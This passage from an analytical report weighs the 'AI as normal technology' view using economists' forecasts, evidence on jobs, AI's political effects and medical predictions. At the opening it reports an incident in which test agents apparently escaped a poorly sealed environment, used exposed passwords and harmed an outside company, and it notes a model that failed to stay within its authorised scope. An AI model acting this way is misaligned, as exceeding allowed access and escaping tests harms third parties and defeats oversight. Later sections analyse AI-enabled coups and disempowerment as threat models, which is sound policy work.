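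Rao (2026), in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes two readings of the Hugging Face attack. Some people see the start of an autonomous machine civilisation, and others see an ordinary security failure, with a badly sealed test environment, exposed passwords and agents that had more access than they needed. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also sees it more as a problem of system design than of alignment. The ordinary reading fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well, since they recommend stricter limits on access, among other controls.

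But even on that reading, the attack is evidence against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They hold that AI does harm when people deploy it, not while companies are developing it, and that a badly behaved system would fail in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with something important. In July, a test harmed a company that wasn't part of it. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't protect against this. On the other hand, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because they think poorly controlled AI is bad for business.

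### If the prediction fails

Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of this advice would still be good if AI developed far faster than they expect. They want companies to report incidents, governments to hire technical experts, and the law to protect whistleblowers, and AI 2027 recommends much the same. Both camps also say that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control over critical systems, and that a rapid advance in AI would be dangerous if a company kept it secret.

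Other parts of the advice depend on the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to powerful AI, including open models that anyone can download, because they worry about a few companies holding too much power. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a company that has published a model can't make everyone delete it, so being ready to change course is not enough. A government that takes the AI 2027 scenario seriously has reason to decide whether the most capable models should be open before any are released.

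Narayanan and Kapoor defended their opposition to drastic measures again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts their view of jobs but not of AI's dangers, and they agree that the two need separate arguments. They also think AI might help attackers more than defenders for a time, which would put hospitals and schools at real risk. A hospital board can therefore accept everything they say about radiologists and still have an urgent reason to secure its network.

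Narayanan and Kapoor oppose measures such as licences for AI models partly because they think these would delay the spread of advanced AI only briefly. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, but the basic techniques of AI are widely known, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. This argument would only partly survive if AI spread through society faster than they predict. The techniques would still be widely known, but if AI took over research as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, a delay of even three months could be very valuable.

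### Whether "normal" is also a presumption

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns of diffusion to apply, unless there is specific evidence otherwise. They therefore ask people who expect radical change to show why AI should be different, whereas an ethicist who presumes radical change asks doubters to show why it won't happen.

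"A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology" suggests that many readers find the core of the view almost tautological because it claims so little. The core claim is that a long chain of causes lies between a better AI model and its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it doesn't follow that the chain takes decades, because a chain with several links can still be quick. The claim about decades depends on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. Those are only a few cases, and none of those technologies could do any of the work of putting itself into use.

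They also decline to give probabilities for AI risk because, they say, no past events are similar enough to learn from. Yet they think past technologies are similar enough to predict how fast AI will spread. This is partly defensible, because many technologies have spread through economies and none has caused human extinction. But then they could say how confident they are about the speed. They call their forecast the median outcome. If they mean this literally, they think there is about an even chance that change will come faster than they describe, and a board that planned only for the median would ignore that chance.

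The view that AI is a normal technology therefore needs the same defence as the presumption. The record of slow adoption supports it fairly well for employment, but much less well for security, because attackers, and agents that escape from tests, don't have to go through the slow stages. Ethicists who accept the view still need to look ahead, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend anticipatory AI ethics. If the company's board adopts their view, it still needs to know what evidence would change its mind. Strong AGI would arrive too late to be a useful sign. The board would have more time to act if it watched for agents that can do important work reliably, or for AI research that continues with hardly any human help.

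## What experts expect for growth and jobs

A board can also look to economists for evidence about the speed of change, because they study how earlier technologies affected output and employment. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They put the same questions to 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes (the "AI experts"), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

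Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, all things considered and under each of the three scenarios mentioned earlier for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

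The sample has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Economists who will spend a working day on questions about AI may take it more seriously than those who ignored the invitation. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference, but nobody could reweight them by interest in AI. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Open Philanthropy funded the survey, but its staff had written about growth of 30% a year, so its influence can't easily explain such modest forecasts.

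### Large advances in AI, small changes in the economy

On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% for rapid progress. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely more than the 2.4% average of the previous five years. Most official and private forecasts are lower, at around 2% for this decade and less for the 2040s.

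The table shows each group's average estimate of the chance of moderate or rapid progress and its median forecasts for 2050, as reported by Karger and colleagues. Participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth, all things considered | Annual growth, rapid scenario | Participation, rapid scenario | Wealth held by richest tenth, rapid scenario |
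|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

The economists' rapid scenario would be a big change, but each part of it has happened before. Karger and colleagues point out that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, that participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and that the richest tenth last owned 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. None of the medians comes near the markers of radical economic change suggested earlier. Even the AI experts' median growth forecast of 5.3% is about a quarter of the 20% a year that would count as radical. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected labour's share of output to fall from about 55% to 45%,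 and the AI experts expected it to fall to 40%, so wages would become less important but would not disappear.

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. They compare the economists' forecast of 55.0% participation in the rapid scenario with 59.2% in the slow one. Applied to about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, the gap of 4.2 percentage points comes to 11 million people, which they round down. "Lost jobs" is a loose description, because the figure would include people who leave the labour force by choice, such as those who retire early because AI has made their shares valuable, as well as workers who are dismissed.

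In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expected faster growth than the economists did, but they expected a median household income of $95,000 in 2050, while the economists expected $100,000. The median was $80,610 in 2023. So a company's board that cares about displaced workers would learn little from the growth rate alone.

Economists most often said that such capable AI would add little to growth because it would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others mentioned the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, an ageing population, and trade wars. The economists estimated that generative AI would assist with about 10% of American working hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. In the rapid scenario they expected only 24%, even though AI in that scenario could outperform people at most tasks. These figures leave out work that AI does with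 nobody present, but they still imply very slow adoption.

The economists may be right about this, since their view agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of earlier technologies. But the survey displayed historical figures prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on these figures, which could have pulled their answers too close to the past.

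### The range behind the medians

Respondents also gave a low and a high forecast, meant to leave a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below the low one and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the economists' median low and high forecasts were 1.0% and 7.0% for growth, and 45.5% and 61% for participation. So the typical economist thought that with extremely capable AI, growth might be lower than it is today or nearly three times as high.

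The AI experts were more divided. Their median best guess for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario was 5.3%, but at least a quarter of them guessed 10% or more, and another quarter guessed about 3% or less.

Karger and colleagues also combined the economists' answers into one distribution, which gives about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Since the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, the chance of both is about 2%. That is unlikely, but it would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce, and few hospitals or companies would ignore a 2% chance of something that serious.

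### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", compared more than a dozen published estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He concluded that the wide disagreement among them "is about the AI, not about the economics", as quoted by Karger and colleagues. He thought forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human work.

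Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's low, middle and high forecasts, once for the forecast made all things considered and once for the rapid scenario.
2. They worked out what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. This is possible because a coherent overall forecast is a mixture of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the person's own probabilities.
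3. They combined everyone's distributions into one.
4. They divided the variance of the combined distribution into four parts, according to whether it came from one person's uncertainty or from disagreement between people, and whether it concerned the outcome in a given scenario or which scenario will happen.

They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4% in the same two cases. Overall, A expects 4.4% growth and B about 2.8%. Most of that gap comes from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is, so the example shows roughly what the results would look like if Cunningham's explanation were right. The table compares the example with the real economists' results.

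| Source of the variance | Imaginary pair | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

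The table's second row shows disagreement about economics, and the bottom row shows disagreement about AI. For the imaginary pair, disagreement about AI matters more. In the economists' growth forecasts, however, disagreement about economics accounts for about fifty times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI. The AI experts' answers show the same pattern as the economists'.

The economists disagreed about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because they didn't think the speed of AI progress would change growth much. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, while the typical economist's range for growth, without assuming any one scenario, ran from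 1.0% to 4.0%. Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from disagreement between them.

This test has two problems. First, each scenario bundles many abilities together, so two people who imagine rapid progress may have different machines in mind. Karger and colleagues concede this, but they found that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Second, the method merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two is more likely as disagreement about economics. Merging them probably matters little for growth in 2030, since a rough calculation from the medians and the spread of probabilities suggests that it accounts for about 2 of the 16 percentage points.

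A more serious problem affects the forecasts for 2050, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Suppose two economists consider the slow scenario. One thinks AI will catch up with people in 2040, and the other thinks it never will. They will give different forecasts for participation in 2050, and the method will attribute the difference to their views on economics, even though it comes from their views on AI. The test is therefore good evidence against Cunningham's explanation for the next few years, but much weaker evidence against it for the later decades, when radical change would most likely happen.

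### Models at the two extremes

Cunningham's comparison also differs in that it covers published models, which vary far more than the survey answers. Daron Acemoglu's model is at the bottom of the range. It estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

In Cunningham's account of Acemoglu's estimate, AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%. Acemoglu's result implies that labour makes up about 57% of a task's total cost, so the total cost would fall by about 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

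Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, and lowers the total to under 0.53%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough or hiring the right candidate, often have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he expects workers to move into these tasks as AI takes over the easy ones, leaving economy-wide productivity almost unchanged. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him.

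The formula is sensitive to its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on each input differently and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu took his 20% from a 2023 study of what language models could do, so it is probably too low for the agents of 2026. But the formula wouldn't forecast explosive growth even with better inputs. If firms automated every task in the economy with the same saving on each, productivity would rise by about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. The formula counts savings on work that people already do but leaves out AI speeding up invention, which the high forecasts depend on.

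Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth. The central one is that AI could remove the limit that the supply of workers places on growth. A country can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers, so each additional factory eventually adds less output because there are too few people to staff it. If AI and robots could do the work, the country could build its workforce as well, and the extra output would pay for more of both. If AI could also do research, the machines would keep improving, and growth would speed up instead of settling at a steady rate.

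Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. That forecast allows for regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. Because it is conditional, anyone who doubts that developers will build such AI should give explosive growth less than even odds. It is also not directly comparable with Acemoglu's estimate, which covers the next ten years and a small share of tasks.

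Erdil later led the work on GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI in which world output grows by 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings. He said he didn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. Cunningham reports that in GATE the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion. The combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that year was about $448 billion, less than a fiftieth of that. Either investors were missing an enormous opportunity or the model leaves out something they know about.

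Potlogea and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, partly defend the model. They added further obstacles, including friction in the labour market and nervous investors, and found that these slowed growth less than they had expected. They conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth is impossible, or that it is certain. This conclusion is sensible because the models' results depend heavily on their assumptions.

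The published models therefore give Cunningham some support. The 18% growth scenario mentioned earlier comes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who assume that AI automates all work within 20 years, whereas Acemoglu assumes that it affects 4.6% of tasks within ten. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* likewise attributes the range of forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists don't. But a model's assumption about how much work AI does covers both what AI can do and how widely firms use it. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume only the capabilities, their median growth forecast was 3.5%, far below 18%. The economists and the modellers would therefore still disagree about growth even if they fully agreed about what AI will be able to do.

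Korinek and Suh's scenario is also a reason to watch wages as well as unemployment. Everyone in it who wants a job has one, but wages fall by about 85%. A company board that had promised to help people when unemployment rose would see no reason to act.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed workers since generative AI became widespread. Older workers saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which is consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

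Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark. But the decline wasn't clearly larger at firms that had adopted generative AI than at firms that hadn't, which is hard to explain if AI was the cause. Karger and colleagues think this result raises the possibility that something else was responsible, such as a broader change in demand. AI could still have contributed, since a firm might hire fewer beginners because it expects to adopt AI soon.

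Other American evidence is mixed. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. In a 2026 analysis, Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Acemoglu said in August 2026 that he saw little wide adoption beyond coding. Taken together, the evidence suggests that AI may be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but that its effect on the whole labour market is still too small to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

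This evidence counts against predictions that AI would already have caused mass unemployment, but it can't show what will happen by 2050. Acemoglu's model, the economists' median forecast and even Korinek and Suh's scenario all allow for a few years of normal-looking national figures. If hiring fell first for beginners and then for experienced workers, and wages fell too, that would be much stronger evidence of radical change than the current numbers.

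### Experts are changing their minds about AI

In an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. The researchers disagreed widely, and an estimate from people who build AI is weak evidence of when anyone will use it. Still, 2047 falls within the period covered by the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth.

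More recent forecasts of AI progress are higher. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys regularly, a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress by 2030 a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. This may be because the panel has different members, but economists may also have raised their forecasts, since the main survey had begun four months earlier and progress in the meantime had surprised even Acemoglu. In their joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 forecasters had also underestimated how long agents could soon work alone, which is some reason to think that forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low.

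The panel's growth forecasts were almost the same as those in the main survey. Its median economist expected growth of 2.5% in 2030 overall, and 3.0% with rapid progress. The forecasts were so similar because economists think AI's abilities make little difference to growth. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 20% adds only a tenth of a point to the overall forecast. More impressive AI models will therefore do little to change these economists' expectations. To change their minds, they would have to see firms adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

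The panel's computer scientists expected much larger effects. For the rapid scenario, their median forecasts were 5% growth in 2030 and 50% participation in 2050, and a quarter of them put participation at 30% or less. Computer scientists presumably know more than economists about what the machines in the scenario could do, but less about how employers and governments would respond. The forecast requires both kinds of knowledge, so it isn't obvious whose judgement a board should prefer.

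Even a shared forecast wouldn't produce agreement about policy. The public's expectations for growth and participation differed only modestly from the economists', but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of the economists. The economists preferred retraining, which 72% of them supported. 62% also wanted better unemployment insurance for people displaced by automation, although their median forecast was that it would change neither growth nor participation. Some valued it as protection for people who lose their jobs, a reason that doesn't depend on how many workers AI displaces.

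## Effects on politics

AI could also change the governments that would have to choose between job guarantees and retraining. People who say that AI will transform politics may mean that it will change what citizens believe, how states work, or who holds power. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one change could happen without another. For example, fake videos could mislead voters without making officials any harder to remove from office, and a ruler could replace his army with machines that obey only him without changing what citizens believe.

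### What citizens believe

In *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Journal of Democracy, October 2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner warned that, with generative AI, targeted misinformation could distort voters' view of politicians so badly that elections would no longer hold them to account. But they thought that most people's political views are hard to change, and that a flood of fakes might instead leave people unsure what to believe. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, was less cautious, comparing deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

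More than half the world's population lived in countries with major elections in 2024. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effects on these elections that people had predicted, and that traditional influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of persuading a mass audience by any means, or even reaching people who have so much else to watch and read. Some people did try to use AI to deceive voters. In New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. But *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, to limit the legal and reputational consequences.

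The pattern was similar in Canada's 2025 election. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 187,778 social media posts and classified 5.9% of the election images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or not political, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X.

Campaigns used AI far more in the US midterms of November 2026 than in 2024. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) puts spending on AI-made ads at $187 million or more, with over 90% supporting Republicans, many of whom lost. According to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, this was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. Campaigns therefore spent about $60,000 at most in 2024, too little to test AI advertising. Even the 2026 total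 was under 3% of the $7 billion that Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) had counted for the whole cycle by late October, if the two counts cover the same kinds of ads. The claim that the ads didn't sway voters comes from political strategists, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because candidates who lost might have lost by more without the ads.

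Kreps and Kriner's worry about trust has held up better than the worry about changed votes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarises research in which deepfakes were more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people felt about a candidate. KPBS reports that about 61% of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about the effect of misleading deepfakes on the midterms. Being concerned isn't the same as rejecting the result, but a losing candidate could exploit that concern. Some deception is also hard for readers to notice. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets, some of which published them.

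### Persuasion in experiments

AI looks much more powerful in experiments than in the elections. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised and retitled preprint whose headline results appear earlier in this report. Its four preregistered experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner, either a person or an AI model, tried to persuade them, and nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

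| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations.

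The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

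In the experiment on donations, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to AI gave about 21p more on average, and people who had talked to one of 18 professional canvassers gave about 7p more.

These results are strong, but they don't show that AI could swing an election by the same amount. The participants volunteered and were paid to talk, whereas most voters would close the chat. If a campaign persuaded one voter in twenty to have such a conversation, and one in ten of those changed their vote, only 0.5% of voters would switch. That could decide a very close race, but if the rival campaign used the same model, the two efforts might largely cancel out.

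The effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had gone too. A campaign could avoid this by talking to people in the last week before a vote. Talking to them repeatedly might also work, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

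So the evidence supports a modest change in what citizens believe, but it doesn't cover a company secretly making its chatbot favour one party. Campaigns struggle to reach an audience, whereas hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The gain from secret bias might therefore be much larger than 0.5%. The rival party couldn't simply buy the same service, so the concern is about who holds power as well as what citizens believe.

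### How states work

A state also has to find out what its citizens want, and AI can interfere with that. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to 7,200 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model much weaker than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI's emails as often as the human ones on three issues, and only 2% less often on average on the other three. A lobbyist could therefore use AI to give legislators a false idea of what voters care about, at very little cost.

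Agencies that ask the public to comment on proposed rules have the same problem. In 2017 bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission more than eight million comments in favour of repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Investigators could spot the campaign because over 90% of the comments were duplicates, but a language model could make every one different. The agency could respond by checking who sent each comment, or by judging the arguments and ignoring how many people make them. Legislators could also use AI to sort their mail and look for fakes.

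This is evidence of a modest change in how officials hear from the public, but we can infer little from it about what happens when officials use AI to decide who gets a benefit or a prison sentence. Governments have used software for such decisions for years, but many of the systems that Narayanan and Kapoor listed were simple statistical formulas, so their record is a poor guide to what more capable AI would do. The evidence so far doesn't support predicting either radical or modest change in these decisions.

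### Who holds power

The earlier point that the strong would have less reason to cooperate with the weak if machines did their work also applies to rulers. Rulers depend on people who can refuse to obey them. Workers can strike, officials can delay an illegal order, and soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd. If AI and robots could replace all of these people, their refusal would do very little to hinder a ruler.

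Since 2025 this argument has had two main versions. In "gradual disempowerment", citizens lose influence without anyone intending it. Ministries replace officials with AI to save time, companies replace workers to save money, and the loss of income tax described earlier leaves governments dependent on a few companies. Each decision looks sensible on its own, but together they remove the state's reasons to listen to its citizens. In an "AI-enabled coup", a few people, such as politicians, military officers or the heads of an AI company, take power deliberately. They would use AI systems loyal to them in place of the soldiers and officials whose help a coup has always required.

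One objection is that democratic governments already listen to people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do very well in most democracies because they vote. Norway has earned a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and it is still a democracy. These examples are good evidence against the view that political rights simply follow from economic usefulness. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and many undemocratic oil states have stayed undemocratic. Norway's rulers also still need Norwegians as soldiers and civil servants. The example therefore suggests only that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose some of their bargaining power, not all of it.

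Another objection is that AI would have to replace people almost completely. In the rapid scenario described earlier, the median economist still expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. A general strike would still hurt a state that relied on half its adults, and the few workers whom AI could not replace might even gain influence. This is a strong objection to gradual disempowerment, at least for the next few decades. It is much weaker against a coup, because the plotters would need to replace only the soldiers and senior officials who could stop them, a far smaller group than the workforce.

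Opponents of a coup, such as journalists, courts and rival politicians, could also use AI to notice the plot and organise against it. How much this would help depends on how close their systems come to matching the plotters'. It would help least if a company kept its best model secret. AI 2027 describes this situation as dangerous, as do Narayanan and Kapoor.

The evidence doesn't yet support the claim that AI has radically changed who holds power, or that it will. It also can't rule out such a change, because there is no precedent for a state that can do without its people. In the slides for *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar considers it possible that AI-enabled authoritarianism will dominate the world by the end of the 2030s, but also that AI will help democracies out of their present crises.

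### Losing control to a safe system

Both versions of the argument assume that citizens lose power because somebody else no longer needs them. Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that citizens could also give power away. If AGI were better than people at writing and enforcing rules, a club might let it settle disputes, then a school might let it allocate places, then a ministry might let it run the hospitals. If it did these things well, people would be tempted to let it choose which problems to work on, and finally to set society's priorities. The safe system mentioned earlier could end self-government in this way, without anyone seizing power and while doing exactly what people asked.

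Lazar and Pascal don't think an off switch would solve this, because they hold that a system is under control only if somebody actually controls it. Citing decades of research on automation, they argue that people who merely supervise a machine tend to fail when it matters. For the same reason, they reject having one AGI control another, and want institutions run by people who can exercise control and are expected to.

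Calling human oversight of automated tasks "a doomed project" is an overstatement. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, and flying is very safe, partly because pilots still practise flying manually. Parliaments also delegate a great deal already. A central bank sets interest rates without asking voters, but parliament chose its goal and can change the law. Delegation to AGI could work the same way if people kept choosing the goals and could still do the work themselves.

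A parliament may have the legal power to take back decisions it has delegated to AI, but be unable to do so in practice once nobody remembers how to run the hospitals. Aligning an AI system also doesn't settle who decides what it should do. An AI company's board still has to ask that question after it has approved every safety test.

### Norms that don't depend on the forecast

Some political norms are worth having whether AI's effects on belief, administration and power turn out small or large. Anyone who uses AI to lobby officials or campaign for votes should say so, and say who is paying. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive, so disclosure probably won't weaken them. It would still let journalists, rivals and regulators find out who is responsible. About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign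 ads, according to KPBS, but not all of those laws require a disclaimer.

A citizen who loses a benefit because of an AI system's decision should be able to appeal to a named official who understands the case and can reverse the decision. This is ordinary fairness if AI only speeds up paperwork. If AI comes to run most of a ministry, the rule also keeps some officials practised at deciding cases, as Lazar and Pascal's argument requires.

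Nobody should be able to direct a powerful AI system in secret or without answering to a body that can dismiss them. An AI company's board could apply this rule now by forbidding executives to give the model hidden political instructions and by letting outsiders test whether it treats rival parties alike. The rule protects voters from a biased chatbot if AI changes politics only modestly, and it would make it harder for the company's leaders to take part in a coup if the change is radical.

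## Effects on medicine

Few people expect AI to change medicine as much as Anthropic's Dario Amodei does. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply, lists some of the results Amodei imagines, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. If he is right, healthy life expectancy could easily rise by ten years, which would count as radical change by the marker suggested earlier.

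The forecast's five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei again describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He sells AI, so his confidence isn't evidence, but other people can check his argument.

### Why biology might speed up

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He thinks people would make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and that powerful AI would in effect provide those researchers. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments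 and directs people or robots to carry them out, rather than software that only analyses data.

His evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work on many at once.

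The point about skill is weaker than it looks, because one famous discovery brings a scientist more money and better students, which make a second discovery easier. The CRISPR example is better, but historians remember the overlooked clue that led to gene editing and forget overlooked clues that would have led nowhere.

Amodei himself names several limits on the speed of progress. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Clean data are scarce, and living things are so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year.

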